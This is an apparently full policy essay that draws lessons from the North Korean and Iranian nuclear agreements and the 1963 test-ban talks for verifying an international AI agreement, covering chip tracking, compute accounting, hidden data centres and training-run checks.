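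*Hinge Points*, by Hecker and Serbin, argues that North Korea pursued both diplomacy and a bomb, and shifted its effort between them as prospects changed. This fits the evidence better than either motive alone. A state that only wanted to cheat would hardly have left its plutonium plants idle for eight years, and one that only wanted normal relations had little reason to help Syria build a reactor. But almost any mix of cooperation and cheating would fit a two-track strategy, so the theory is hard to disprove. It also leaves open whether North Korea would have given up the secret track if the United States had delivered promptly. Nobody outside North Korea's leadership knows exactly when the enrichment effort became serious, so we cannot tell whether it was a response to American delays.

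Wit and colleagues argue that a good agreement leaves the side providing the benefits better off every day the other side complies, and not much worse off if the other side cheats. The plutonium freeze met that test even in October 2002, because North Korea had not restarted its reactor or touched the fuel rods. Hecker argues that the Bush administration ended the deal after discovering the enrichment without comparing the danger from a young centrifuge programme with the danger from 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium that North Korea could separate within months.

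The choice of penalty made this worse. Under the agreement, the oil compensated North Korea for the energy it lost by freezing its reactors. By stopping the oil, KEDO withdrew compensation for the one obligation that North Korea was clearly meeting, while construction of the new reactors continued slowly. KEDO could instead have halted construction and kept supplying oil while the two governments bargained over uranium. Losing the $4.6 billion project would also have been a heavy penalty, which weakens a possible defense of the administration, that continued oil shipments would have taught North Korea it could cheat without punishment.

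### What the freeze prevented

At 6 kilograms a year, the small reactor could have made at most 48 kilograms of plutonium in eight years of continuous operation. The freeze also kept the 25 to 30 kilograms in the stored rods from being separated for those eight years. Together, these amounts come to roughly 75 kilograms, or about nine of the IAEA's significant quantities.

The estimate becomes much larger if it includes the unfinished reactors. All three reactors could have made 282 kilograms a year, and *Going Critical* (2004), a book by Wit, Poneman and Gallucci, puts the potential at about thirty bombs a year. In 1995 the American defence secretary expected North Korea to finish one of the large reactors that year and the other in 1996. But North Korea told the IAEA that it had made only about half the graphite blocks for the first and none for the second. Its economy then collapsed, and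 famine followed. It never completed either reactor, even after 2002, when the agreement no longer restrained it. The thirty-bomb figure therefore better describes what American officials feared in 1994 than what the freeze prevented, although eight years of neglect during the freeze may partly explain why North Korea never finished the reactors.

It is also uncertain whether North Korea already had a bomb when the freeze began. American intelligence judged in the mid-1990s that North Korea had made one or possibly two, according to the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK (North Korea) Chronology for 2002*, while Hecker thinks it had none in 2000. The agreement postponed the inspections that might have settled the question.

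### North Korea's later programme

Later negotiators tried similar exchanges with a stronger opponent. In a joint statement of September 2005, North Korea agreed to abandon its weapons in return for energy aid and normal relations, but the deal broke down over American financial sanctions and a dispute about the promised reactors. North Korea shut its reactor again in 2007, and the next year it blew up the cooling tower and handed over 18,000 pages of operating records, while continuing to enrich uranium in secret. According to Hecker, hardliners in Washington then demanded stricter verification, and the exchange stalled as Kim Jong Il recovered from a stroke.

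An agreement between the United States and North Korea in February 2012 lasted only weeks. The two governments issued separate statements instead of a common text, and North Korea maintained that a ban on long-range missile tests did not cover satellite launches. Its attempt to launch a satellite in April ended the deal. At a 2019 summit in Hanoi, Kim Jong Un offered to close Yongbyon, but Donald Trump did not accept the terms. *The Incoherence of the Policymakers* (2025), a review published by 38 North, argues that throughout this later period Washington demanded irreversible steps and offered none in return.

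Hecker and Serbin estimate that North Korea had enough material for 4 to 6 bombs in 2008, about 25 in 2016 and about 45 (range 20 to 60) at the end of 2020. Its sixth test, in 2017, had a yield of 200 to 250 kilotons and was probably of a hydrogen bomb. In 2026 the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, described the arsenal as "rapidly expanding".

### Small steps and what comes after the last one

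Trading in small steps limits what either side can lose. Suppose each side loses 60 by making its full concession and gains 100 from the other's. If they trade all at once, whoever moves first risks 60. If they trade in ten equal steps, the first mover risks only 6 at a time, and each completed step leaves both sides better off by 4. A side that accepts the other's first step and withholds its own avoids losing 6 but gives up a net gain of 36 from the nine remaining steps.

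Cheating becomes tempting near the end. At the ninth step it still saves 6, but only one step worth 4 remains. If the other side expects this, it will not begin the ninth step. There is then nothing to lose by cheating at the eighth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier step. The parties can avoid this problem if completing the schedule gives the side that might cheat a lasting benefit worth more than 6. The Agreed Framework had such a benefit, because North Korea would have needed foreign fuel for its new reactors for decades.

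Its main weakness was that the steps were very unequal. Oil came in shiploads, and each side could see within weeks whether the other was doing its part. The reactors were a single huge benefit, worth almost nothing to North Korea until KEDO finished them, and North Korea's most important steps all depended on them. Even a finished reactor would have helped little at first, because the country's electricity grid could not have carried its output and no KEDO member wanted to pay for a new grid. In 2000 the Clinton administration reportedly considered replacing one reactor with a conventional power plant, according to the Congressional Research Service (2001). Several small plants, each tied to one step, would have suited the exchange better.

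### Benefits in a third party's hands

KEDO shared the cost and gave each government a way to defend the deal at home, but it did not make delivery reliable. It had to raise money for the oil as it went along, so the shipments still depended on the same legislatures. Japan put $19 million into a fund to cover shortages, enough for only about four months' supply at the average price. If the members had paid for a year's oil in advance, North Korea would have had much less reason to doubt the next shipment.

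KEDO's board also consisted of the governments that were paying, and it stopped the oil when its most powerful member wanted it to. A real escrow agent would hold the benefit for both parties, release it when the recipient met agreed conditions, and withhold it otherwise. In 2002, such an agent would have needed a rule on whether secret enrichment justified stopping payment for a plutonium freeze. Negotiators who want an independent agent therefore have to settle such questions beforehand.

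### Hard parts first or last

The negotiators got the freeze within a month by postponing inspections of North Korea's past nuclear activity. Wit and colleagues argue for dealing with the most urgent danger first, because talks that link every issue tend to stall. The Bush administration later wanted all its demands fully met before it offered much in return, and North Korea kept producing plutonium in the meantime.

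Postponement caused two problems that the negotiators could have reduced. Evidence of past production deteriorated while the IAEA waited, and North Korea could refuse to preserve it by arguing that inspections were not yet due. A clause requiring North Korea to preserve all relevant evidence from the first day would have removed that excuse without forcing the country to reveal anything early. The schedule also left the fuel rods in North Korea until near the end, so it could return to making bombs within months of the agreement's collapse. North Korea probably valued the rods as insurance, and might have wanted far more than oil in exchange for sending them abroad earlier.

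The agreement also had no separate terms for uranium. It set out a freeze, monitoring and regular benefits for plutonium, but covered enrichment only through the reference to the 1992 declaration. With a separate uranium track, Washington could have suspended the benefits attached to it without disturbing the plutonium freeze. The drawback of separate tracks is that a state may cheat on one and keep collecting the benefits of the other.

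### A staged exchange for AI

The MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes a hypothetical example, not a recommendation, of how the United States and China could reach its limits in stages. They would begin with joint declarations and some tracking of chips, then exchange confidential information about data centres and give notice of large training runs. Next they would test ways of checking how chips are used while they negotiate binding limits. The limits would take effect only after these steps. The draft sets out the order of the steps but mostly leaves open what each side would receive for taking them.

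For each stage, the table adds a benefit for a state that accepts limits in return for hosted computing. It also adds an equivalent for two rivals that give each other no such benefits.

| Stage | What a party does | Benefit to a recipient state | Exchange between rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Lists its large data centres and seals its records of past training runs | A first monthly allowance of hosted computing | Each hands over its list on the same day |
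| Trial inspections | Admits inspectors to a few sites | A larger allowance, paid for a year ahead | Each opens the same number of comparable sites |
| Limits | Keeps training runs below the agreed size | The full allowance for as long as it complies | Both limits start on the same day |

Hosted computing suits small steps much better than reactors did. A provider can supply it by the hour, and the recipient can use it immediately. The provider's records also show how much the recipient has used, whereas KEDO lost track of its oil whenever a meter failed. If the computing allowance continues after the limits take effect, it also provides the lasting benefit that keeps the final steps from unravelling. The neutral reserve suggested earlier could hold the prepaid computing.

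Sealing the records at the first stage would prevent the loss of evidence that troubled the IAEA. A developer could give a neutral custodian encrypted copies of its training logs and records of its chip purchases, and hand over the key only when full inspections begin. This would keep the information from the other side until then, while preventing the developer from secretly altering the records.

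Separate tracks are harder to arrange for AI than for nuclear weapons. North Korea's secret uranium programme did not make its frozen plutonium plants more productive. In AI, better methods allow more capable models to be trained with the same compute, so a breach of the research rules would also weaken the training limit. The parties could still keep that limit in force after such a breach, but they would need a rule for lowering it.

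The hardest choice is when the limits should start. The Agreed Framework began with the freeze and left the full accounting until last, while the MIRI sequence puts disclosure and testing before any limit. Waiting until inspections have been tested makes sense if the parties have more time than Amodei's warning suggests. But if disclosure and testing took 18 months, developers could train several new generations of models in that time, and each side would have a reason to rush to finish its largest training runs before the limits began.

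North Korea could freeze first because inspectors needed only a few days to confirm that three known plants had shut down and that construction at two others had stopped. Inspectors could not confirm a halt in frontier training that quickly. The parties could still begin by temporarily capping training runs at the size of the largest run either has declared, relying at first on declarations and whatever their intelligence services can observe. These checks would be weak in the early months, but a compliant party would lose little under that cap if the other side cheated.

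## Inspecting declared sites and looking for hidden ones

North Korea froze the plants that inspectors knew about and worked on enriching uranium elsewhere. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), had reason to expect the same from Iran. Acton pointed out in *Iran Ain’t Gonna Sneak Out Under This Deal* (2015) that Iran had enriched uranium at four sites and had failed to declare three of them as IAEA rules required.

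Iran could try to make enough material for a bomb in its declared plants before anyone stopped it, which specialists call breakout. It could also build other plants in secret, which they call sneak-out. The JCPOA relied mainly on numerical limits to slow a breakout and on wide-ranging inspections to expose a sneak-out.

### The limits

The deal's first annex, *Nuclear-related measures*, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), sets out the limits. Most of the periods began on 16 January 2016, when the parties started to carry out the deal.

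| Subject | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | 3.67% uranium-235 | 15 years |
| Enriched uranium stock | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas at that level, or the equivalent | 15 years |
| Working centrifuges | 5,060 of the oldest model, the IR-1, all at Natanz | 10 years |
| Newer centrifuges | Small-scale testing only | Mostly 10 years |
| Underground plant at Fordow | No uranium, and at most 1,044 IR-1s | 15 years |
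| Separating plutonium from spent fuel | None | 15 years |
| Arak reactor | A new design of at most 20 megawatts, with all spent fuel sent abroad | Life of the reactor |
| Weapons design work | No computer models of nuclear explosions and no work on certain detonators | No end date |

As first designed, the Arak reactor could have made one or two weapons' worth of plutonium a year, according to Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*. Under the new design, a load of fuel would hold about 1.1 kilograms of plutonium after 250 days in the reactor. Iran would have had to run the reactor for about five years to accumulate 8 kilograms, which the IAEA counts as a significant quantity. Iran had also promised to ship each load out of the country, normally within a year of unloading it.

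### What gave a year of warning

American negotiators had instructions to lengthen Iran's breakout time to a year and keep it there for a decade or more, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary, put the existing breakout time at two to three months in *Testimony before the Senate Foreign Affairs Committee* (2015). To reach the target, negotiators could allow Iran more centrifuges if it kept less enriched uranium, or the reverse.

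Engineers measure the work of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, estimates that turning natural uranium into enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 SWU. An IR-1 centrifuge manages about 1 SWU a year at best, so a rough formula is

breakout time in years = 5,000 ÷ (number of centrifuges × SWU a year from each)

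With 18,000 IR-1s, about as many as Iran had installed, this gives 3.3 months. With the permitted 5,060, it gives just under a year.

The formula assumes that Iran starts from natural uranium. But in 2015 Iran had 7.6 tonnes of low-enriched uranium gas, according to *Uranium*, a chapter in the Harvard Belfer Center's guide to the deal. At 3.5% enrichment, that gas contained about 180 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly seven times what the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb. Heinonen estimated that 18,000 centrifuges fed with it would need only four to six weeks to make enough uranium for a bomb. The JCPOA allowed Iran 300 kilograms of the gas, which contains about 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235, less than a third of the IAEA's amount.

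Neither cap would have been enough alone. On Heinonen's figures, 5,060 centrifuges using the old uranium stock would have needed three to five months to enrich enough for a bomb, and 18,000 using the new stock would have needed about three months.

The one-year estimate could easily have been off by a few months. It was based on the poor performance of Iran's IR-1 centrifuges so far, and it assumed that Iran would keep its machines in an arrangement badly suited to making weapons-grade uranium. Heinonen calculated shorter times than the US government did for similar limits and asked what assumptions the government had used. Another critic, Alan Kuperman, objected that Iran would keep about 14,000 spare centrifuges, which it could put back into use. The Brookings commentary replies that Iran had installed only about 11,000 in its two fastest years, and that inspectors would be very unlikely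 to miss an attempt to reinstall the spares.

Breakout time also includes only the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Iran would have needed several more months to turn the uranium gas into a weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*, although it could have hidden that work more easily.

A one-year breakout time is useful only if someone notices the breakout early. Heinonen divided breakout time into the time needed to detect a breakout and the time left to act. If Iran did not hide its work, the IAEA would notice within about two weeks, and its board would need another week or two to respond. If Iran did hide it, inspectors would depend on samples of dust and residue that take at least two months to analyse, and a second round would take about another month. Iran's old breakout time could have run out before the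 laboratories finished. A full year would in principle leave about nine months to act, but Heinonen doubted the one-year figure and expected administrative delays, so he thought governments might have only three or four.

### From the mine to the centrifuge

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019), the official estimate apparently assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, but Iran would probably have used secret ones. A cap on declared centrifuges doesn't limit hidden ones, but a hidden enrichment plant still needs uranium, a way to turn it into gas, and centrifuges. The JCPOA let inspectors watch the places where Iran would normally get all three.

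- Mills crush uranium ore and concentrate it into a powder called yellowcake. For 25 years, the IAEA could check that all of Iran's yellowcake, including imports, went to a declared conversion plant.
- The conversion plant at Esfahan turns yellowcake into uranium hexafluoride. Because inspectors knew how much yellowcake arrived, they could compare it with the amount of gas that came out.
- Natanz was the only place where Iran could enrich uranium for 15 years. An enrichment plant anywhere else would therefore break the deal, whatever Iran said it was for.
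- In the centrifuge workshops, inspectors could count and number every rotor tube and bellows, the main spinning parts, for 20 years. They could also monitor the machines that made them.
- Iran had to buy nuclear-related goods from abroad through a channel supervised by a Procurement Working Group. If an intelligence service found a purchase outside the channel, it had evidence of a violation without having to find the plant.

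Without this monitoring, Iran could have diverted yellowcake and rotors from its ordinary production and hidden only the enrichment plant. The monitoring meant that it would also have had to hide its sources of yellowcake and rotors. Suppose a secret programme has five parts, each with an independent 20% chance of being discovered in a year. The chance that all five go undetected that year is 0.8^5, or 33%, compared with 80% for a single hidden plant. In practice, the difference would be smaller, because a government that hides one part well will probably hide the others well too.

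Heinonen describes how Iran could also have skipped several stages by moving low-enriched gas from Natanz to a small hidden plant. The stock cap helped here too, because even all 300 kilograms would not have been enough for a bomb.

For the same reason, the negotiators chose to store Iran's surplus centrifuges instead of destroying them. If the centrifuges had been destroyed, as Kuperman wanted, Iran would have demanded a factory to replace machines that wore out, and analysts would have had trouble telling its legal production from secret work. With the old machines in storage as spare parts, Iran had little reason to make new ones.

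### Seals, cameras and the 24-day process

Inspectors cannot watch every machine in person. They depend on continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where monitored material or equipment is. A seal on a storeroom shows whether anyone has opened it since the last visit, and cameras record what happens between visits. Inspectors could also use electronic seals that reported their status. Online enrichment monitors at Natanz measured the gas as it flowed through the pipes, so the agency could promptly see if Iran enriched uranium above 3.67%.

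Yukiya Amano, then the agency's director general, described the scale of the work in *IAEA Director General on Iran Nuclear Deal*, a November 2017 speech. Inspectors had placed about 2,000 seals and were spending about 3,000 days a year in Iran, twice as many as in 2013. Cameras in Iran took about half of the surveillance images the IAEA collected worldwide. Monitoring the deal cost €9.2 million a year, and more than half of the 2018 budget had to come from voluntary contributions.

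The agency's access to other places rested on the Additional Protocol, a supplement to ordinary safeguards. It entitles inspectors to visit a location within 24 hours, and in some cases within two, but has no procedure for quickly overruling a state that refuses. The JCPOA added one:

1. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days from the agency's request to agree on access or on another way of settling its concerns.
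2. If they could not agree, a Joint Commission had seven days to decide what Iran must do. Five of its eight members were enough, so the United States and the Europeans could outvote Iran, Russia and China.
3. Iran then had three days to comply. If it still refused, the other parties could bring back sanctions.

The 24 days began with the formal request for access. Before making that request, the IAEA had to explain its concerns to Iran and ask for clarification, and the annex sets no deadline for that exchange.

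Critics had wanted inspections "anytime, anywhere". David Albright, president of the Institute for Science and International Security, took no position on the deal but examined its weaknesses in Senate testimony, *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)* (2015). He thought Iran could probably remove the evidence of explosives tests, a small centrifuge workshop or a few hundred advanced centrifuges within 24 days. He thought it would struggle to hide thousands of centrifuges, a reactor, a reprocessing plant or any explosives work that used natural uranium.

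Both sides of the argument cited Iran's earlier attempts to clean up suspect sites. In 2003 Iran delayed a visit to the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran for six months and renovated the building, but inspectors still found enriched uranium in a ventilation duct that nobody had replaced. Moniz and Acton took this as proof that traces outlast a short delay. Albright thought Iran had learned from the mistake. At its next suspect site, Lavizan-Shian, it demolished the buildings and scraped away the soil, and inspectors found no nuclear material. That work took many months, but Albright worried that Iran would design its next secret site so that it could remove the evidence quickly.

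A small plant would also have to stay hidden for much longer than 24 days. Iran's second-generation centrifuges each produce 3 to 5 SWU a year, according to the Washington Institute. At 5 SWU each, 300 of them would take more than three years to make enough material for a bomb from natural uranium. Iran was still developing centrifuges with ten to twenty times the output of the IR-1, and 300 of those would take 10 to 20 months. Either plant would need more than 3.5 tonnes of uranium from outside the monitored mills.

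The strongest remaining objection, Albright's, concerns weapons work that uses no uranium. Truthout's *Ex-IAEA Official Uses Misleading Claims to Attack Iran Deal* reports a reply from Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, that by the time a state is making bomb parts, only days remain and any response would come too late. That is a good reason to concentrate on nuclear material, but it only partly answers Albright's objection, because a state can test explosives years before it has any of that material.

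### Military sites and past weapons work

The deal did not exempt military sites. Amano said the agency went wherever it had reason to go, whether a site was military or civilian, and had visited every location it needed to. The agency kept those locations confidential, so outsiders could not tell how far inspectors had tested Iran's willingness to open military sites. Albright had urged the agency to request access to sites linked to past weapons work soon after the deal took effect.

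In 2011 Amano listed 12 areas in which Iran appeared to have worked on a nuclear weapon. Iran agreed in 2015 to answer the IAEA's questions, and that December Amano reported that it had done such work before the end of 2003, but had not got beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring some relevant skills. The IAEA's board then closed the matter, which cleared the way for sanctions relief.

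Albright had warned against lifting sanctions before Iran properly answered questions about its earlier work. If inspectors don't know who did that work, where, and how far it got, they will have trouble showing that it has stopped. The Obama administration replied that Iran was unlikely to admit to a weapons programme, and that American intelligence knew enough to help inspectors check without a confession. The administration was probably right that insisting on a confession would have risked the deal. But its approach left the IAEA dependent on foreign intelligence services to know where to look.

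The ban on weapons design work named the forbidden activities but included no inspection rules for them, so the agency had to rely on its general powers under the Additional Protocol. Inspectors have little chance of finding a simulation on a laptop, whereas they can weigh uranium gas.

### Missiles and expiry dates

A nuclear weapons programme needs material, a working bomb and a means of delivery, as Singh, a Washington Institute critic of the JCPOA, told the Senate in 2015. The deal did not limit missiles, and in January 2019 American intelligence still described Iran's stock of ballistic missiles as the largest in the region, according to The Iran Primer. The deal's defenders could answer that a missile is far less dangerous without a nuclear warhead. Pauly argues that keeping missiles out of the talks also helped make the American offer believable.

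Expiry was a more serious weakness. After ten years, Iran could begin replacing its IR-1s with better machines. Its enrichment plan was confidential, but the Institute for Science and International Security (2016) saw a copy and estimated that breakout time would fall to four months by year 13. *Uranium* includes conflicting estimates for year 15, from a few weeks to three months. After that, the caps on enrichment and stocks would end too, and Albright expected breakout time to shrink to days. Inspectors would then probably detect a breakout too late for anyone to stop it.

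Defenders of the deal replied that Iran could have reached the same point much sooner without it. They also noted that safeguards would continue after the limits expired. The second reply is weaker because inspections give warning only while the limits keep breakout time long. Iran's continued compliance with the Additional Protocol was not guaranteed either, since Iran was applying it provisionally and its parliament had not ratified it.

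### The record to 2018

In January 2016 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken all the steps required for sanctions relief. Later that year Iran twice slightly exceeded its 130-tonne limit on heavy water, which the Arak reactor used, and shipped the excess abroad.

The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2018) goes through the deal paragraph by paragraph. Dated 24 May, about two weeks after President Trump announced the American withdrawal, it reports that Iran had not enriched uranium above 3.67%. Iran had 123.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, about 61% of the 202.8 kilograms allowed (the amount contained in the deal's limit of 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride gas). It had no more than 5,060 centrifuges installed at the main Natanz plant, and all the surplus machines were still in monitored storage.

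The report's conclusions about hidden activities are more tentative. IAEA inspectors had visited every site they needed to see under the Additional Protocol, but the agency added that "timely and proactive cooperation" would increase confidence. Its evaluation of whether Iran had any undeclared material or activities "remained ongoing". The IAEA had confirmed that Iran was keeping to the numerical limits and had found no secret programme, but it had not ruled one out.

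American intelligence agencies reached a similar view from their own sources. In February 2018 they reported that the deal had given inspectors better access and had lengthened the time Iran needed to make enough material for a bomb from a few months to about a year, according to The Iran Primer. The IAEA did not rule on compliance itself. Amano stressed that it reported facts for the parties to judge.

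### How much certainty to demand

The JCPOA's designers decided how much time they wanted to respond to a violation, then set the limits to provide it. Negotiators could do the same for another technology. They would estimate how long inspectors need to detect a violation and governments need to respond, then set limits so that a cheater would need more than that total time to gain a decisive advantage. Inspectors would check the inputs at several points so that a cheater could not simply divert them from legal production. The limits would have to tighten as detection gets slower or the technology gets faster, whereas the JCPOA's were due to loosen on fixed dates.

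No inspection system guarantees success. Heinonen warned in 2015 that "good enough" monitoring might not stop Iran. Acton replied that the deal should be judged by whether it made a secret programme more or less likely, not by whether it was perfect. Without the deal, inspectors would have had weaker powers to look for hidden plants.

Demanding more certainty can make an agreement harder to reach. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) draws this warning for AI from the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban. Instruments could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites in the Soviet Union. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. Daley notes that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not the results of a technical calculation.

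Suppose, for illustration, that instruments leave 50 tremors a year unexplained, and that ten of them are secret tests. Inspecting three of the tremors at random would give about a 50% chance of finding at least one test, and inspecting seven would give about an 81% chance. The extra inspections help, but even three would make a programme of secret tests very risky.

The gap had narrowed by April. The Western governments were then reportedly considering 30 inspections over several years, or slightly more than four a year, according to Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*. But Khrushchev was hinting that he might withdraw his own offer, and the two sides still disagreed about how inspections would work, so the number was probably not the only reason the talks failed. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, and both countries continued testing underground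 for more than 25 years.

Daley's standard for verifying an AI agreement is that inspectors should detect serious cheating early enough for the other side to respond. A system that detects a banned training run only after the developer has finished and copied the model would fail that standard, even if its findings were certain. Daley expects opponents, however, to treat every conceivable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify the agreement.

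## Checking AI chips, training runs and model development

Inspectors in Iran followed uranium from the mine to the centrifuge. To check a limit on AI training, they would have to follow chips from the factory to the data centre and then work out what the chips were computing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the job into four claims that inspectors would need to confirm:

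- The developer really did the training and other work it declared.
- That work kept to the rules.
- The declared data centres did no other large job in secret.
- Nobody has a large undeclared data centre or a large scattered stock of chips.

A cheater has to defeat only one of these checks and will pick the weakest, which is probably the last one at present. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reviewed eight proposals for AI agreements and found that the proposals focus more on chips already under inspection than on finding hidden ones.

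### Counting chips from the factory onwards

New AI chips are in one way easier to track than uranium, because their production depends on so few companies. These include TSMC, its supplier ASML, and the only three makers of the fast memory that the chips need (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron). Inspectors at these plants could record each chip's serial number and compare chip output with memory deliveries. A factory that received memory for 100,000 chips but reported making 90,000 would have to account for the other 10,000. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier chips in the next few years, because such plants are too large and complex.

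*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a registry to track each chip after it leaves the factory. Owners would report which chips they hold and where, and update the entry after every sale. Inspectors would visit data centres and look for a random sample of the registered chips. The sample can be small. If an owner has removed 2% of the chips, checking 150 at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, because 0.98^150 is about 0.05. If the owner has removed only 0.1%, inspectors need to check about 3,000. Between visits, cameras and guarded exits would show whether anyone had moved chips, much as American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of each other's missile plants.

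Timing a chip's replies to a server could also help prove where the chip is. The server sends a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside the chip, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that completes the round trip within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer. Repeating the test from several servers in different places narrows down the location. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

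The scheme fails if somebody extracts the key, because another computer can then answer in the chip's place. It also provides no information about a chip that its owner never registered or never connects to the internet.

### The chips already sold

When an agreement began, millions of AI chips that no inspector had ever tracked would already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. It matched only 15% of the 20.2 million chips to particular buildings.

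This does not mean that 85% of the chips are hidden, because Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public sources. An inspectorate could also demand sales records. But even if those records matched declarations for 99% of the chips, about 200,000 would still be missing, enough for twenty clusters of 10,000. Many of these discrepancies would have innocent explanations, such as breakdowns, resales and sloppy paperwork. The IAEA struggled to check North Korea's initial declaration in 1992, even though it concerned only 90 grams of plutonium.

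Smuggling makes the count even less certain, especially for China. Ansari quotes the researcher Haydn Belfield, who judged in 2025 that most assessments found some diversion of controlled chips but considered it small. Huang's admission in 2026 and the signs that banned chips were used to develop Chinese models make it harder to accept that the diversion was small, but neither shows how many chips were smuggled.

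A Chinese government that wanted an agreement would also face the problem Pauly describes, in which complying exposes past misdeeds. If its companies declared smuggled chips, they would give Washington proof of the smuggling. Negotiators could offer an amnesty for any chip declared in the first few months.

Inspectors could search for the rest with satellites, which can pick out a large data centre by its cooling equipment and, in infrared images, by its heat. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Scher and Thiergart are more cautious and think searching for buildings may work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips matter. Smaller sites look like ordinary buildings, and a state could put a larger one underground or underwater. Baker and colleagues argue that hiding a data centre creates new risks for the cheat. For example,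 few companies know how to build one underwater, and their employees might talk.

If inspectors tracked every new chip, the hidden stock could not grow, and the search for it would matter mainly at the start. But newer chips do more computation per watt, so the newer the hidden chips are, the more computing power fits into a building that satellite images might not reveal.

### How fast a hidden cluster could break the limit

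Suppose a state hides 10,000 H100-equivalents, about one for every 2,000 chips in Epoch AI's count. At 40% of full speed they perform

10,000 × 0.4 × 10^15 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP a second

A training run of 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI draft treaty, would take about three days. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 290 days.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
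|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

American negotiators wanted a year's warning of an Iranian bomb. A training limit of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP would give inspectors the same warning if someone had hidden 10,000 H100 chips, because those chips would take about a year to reach the limit. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would have to be sure that nobody had hidden more than about 80 H100s, which fit in a few racks, to have a year's warning.

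Even a full year would help less than it did in Iran, because the Iranian estimate assumed a breakout at declared plants, where inspectors expected to notice within about two weeks. Nobody would be watching the hidden cluster, so the margin would help only if a satellite, an informant or a power bill revealed the site before the run ended. If 50,000 chips can stay hidden, as Scher and Thiergart's caution about satellites suggests, the run would take 58 days instead of 290. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, a cluster of 10,000 chips could next year match the capability of today's 10^26 FLOP run in about 96 days.

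However, crossing a training limit is less decisive than having enough uranium for a bomb. DeepSeek trained V3 with three times as much compute as the MIRI ceiling allows, so a secret run just above that ceiling would probably produce nothing that the other side lacked. The more relevant measure is how long a violator would need to train a model that gave it a decisive advantage. The IAEA can use 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as a benchmark, but nobody can confidently name the equivalent amount of training.

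### Accounting for the declared chips

Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting for declared data centres. The operator reports every large job, and inspectors check that the reported jobs account for all the computing the chips could have done. Cloud companies already log chip-hours, power use and network traffic for billing, but a state that wanted to cheat could have them falsify the logs.

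Inspectors have to count chip-hours accurately. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can explain 90% of them, the remaining 720,000 are enough for a training run of 10^24 FLOP at 40% of full speed. At a site with 100,000 chips, 1% of the month's chip-hours is enough for the same run.

Inspectors can confirm that a declared training run really happened by repeating parts of it. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights and records the data and code used in each stretch between saves. It also gives the inspectors a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Later the inspectors choose some stretches at random, start from the saved weights, redo the calculations and see whether they arrive at the next saved weights. If 5% of the stretches are false, repeating 60 gives a 95% chance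 of catching at least one. In a run with 10,000 stretches, those 60 take 0.6% of the original computing.

Two runs of the same calculation can give slightly different results even when nobody cheats, because chips round numbers in different ways. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) therefore uses two tests in a similar scheme for customers of commercial AI services. Matching hashes show that nobody changed the data, and results that agree within a small tolerance show that the provider did the calculation correctly. A developer might still invent a record that passes, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such fakes as an unsolved problem. Inspectors also need compute accounting, because a genuine record of one run doesn't rule out a second run.

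To redo the calculations, inspectors need the developer's weights and code, which the developer wants to keep from a rival. Baker and colleagues suggest using a small cluster that both sides guard. The inspecting side supplies and runs the machines, while the developer's side controls the outer room and everything that leaves it. Ideally, only a yes or a no would leave. Scher and Thiergart call such mutually trusted computing "a tall order".

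### Sensors, taps and slower links

Sensors on a chip's power supply need no access to code or weights. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached a current probe to one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of work. Software learned what the current looked like when the chip was idle or running a finished model, and raised an alarm when the pattern changed. It caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

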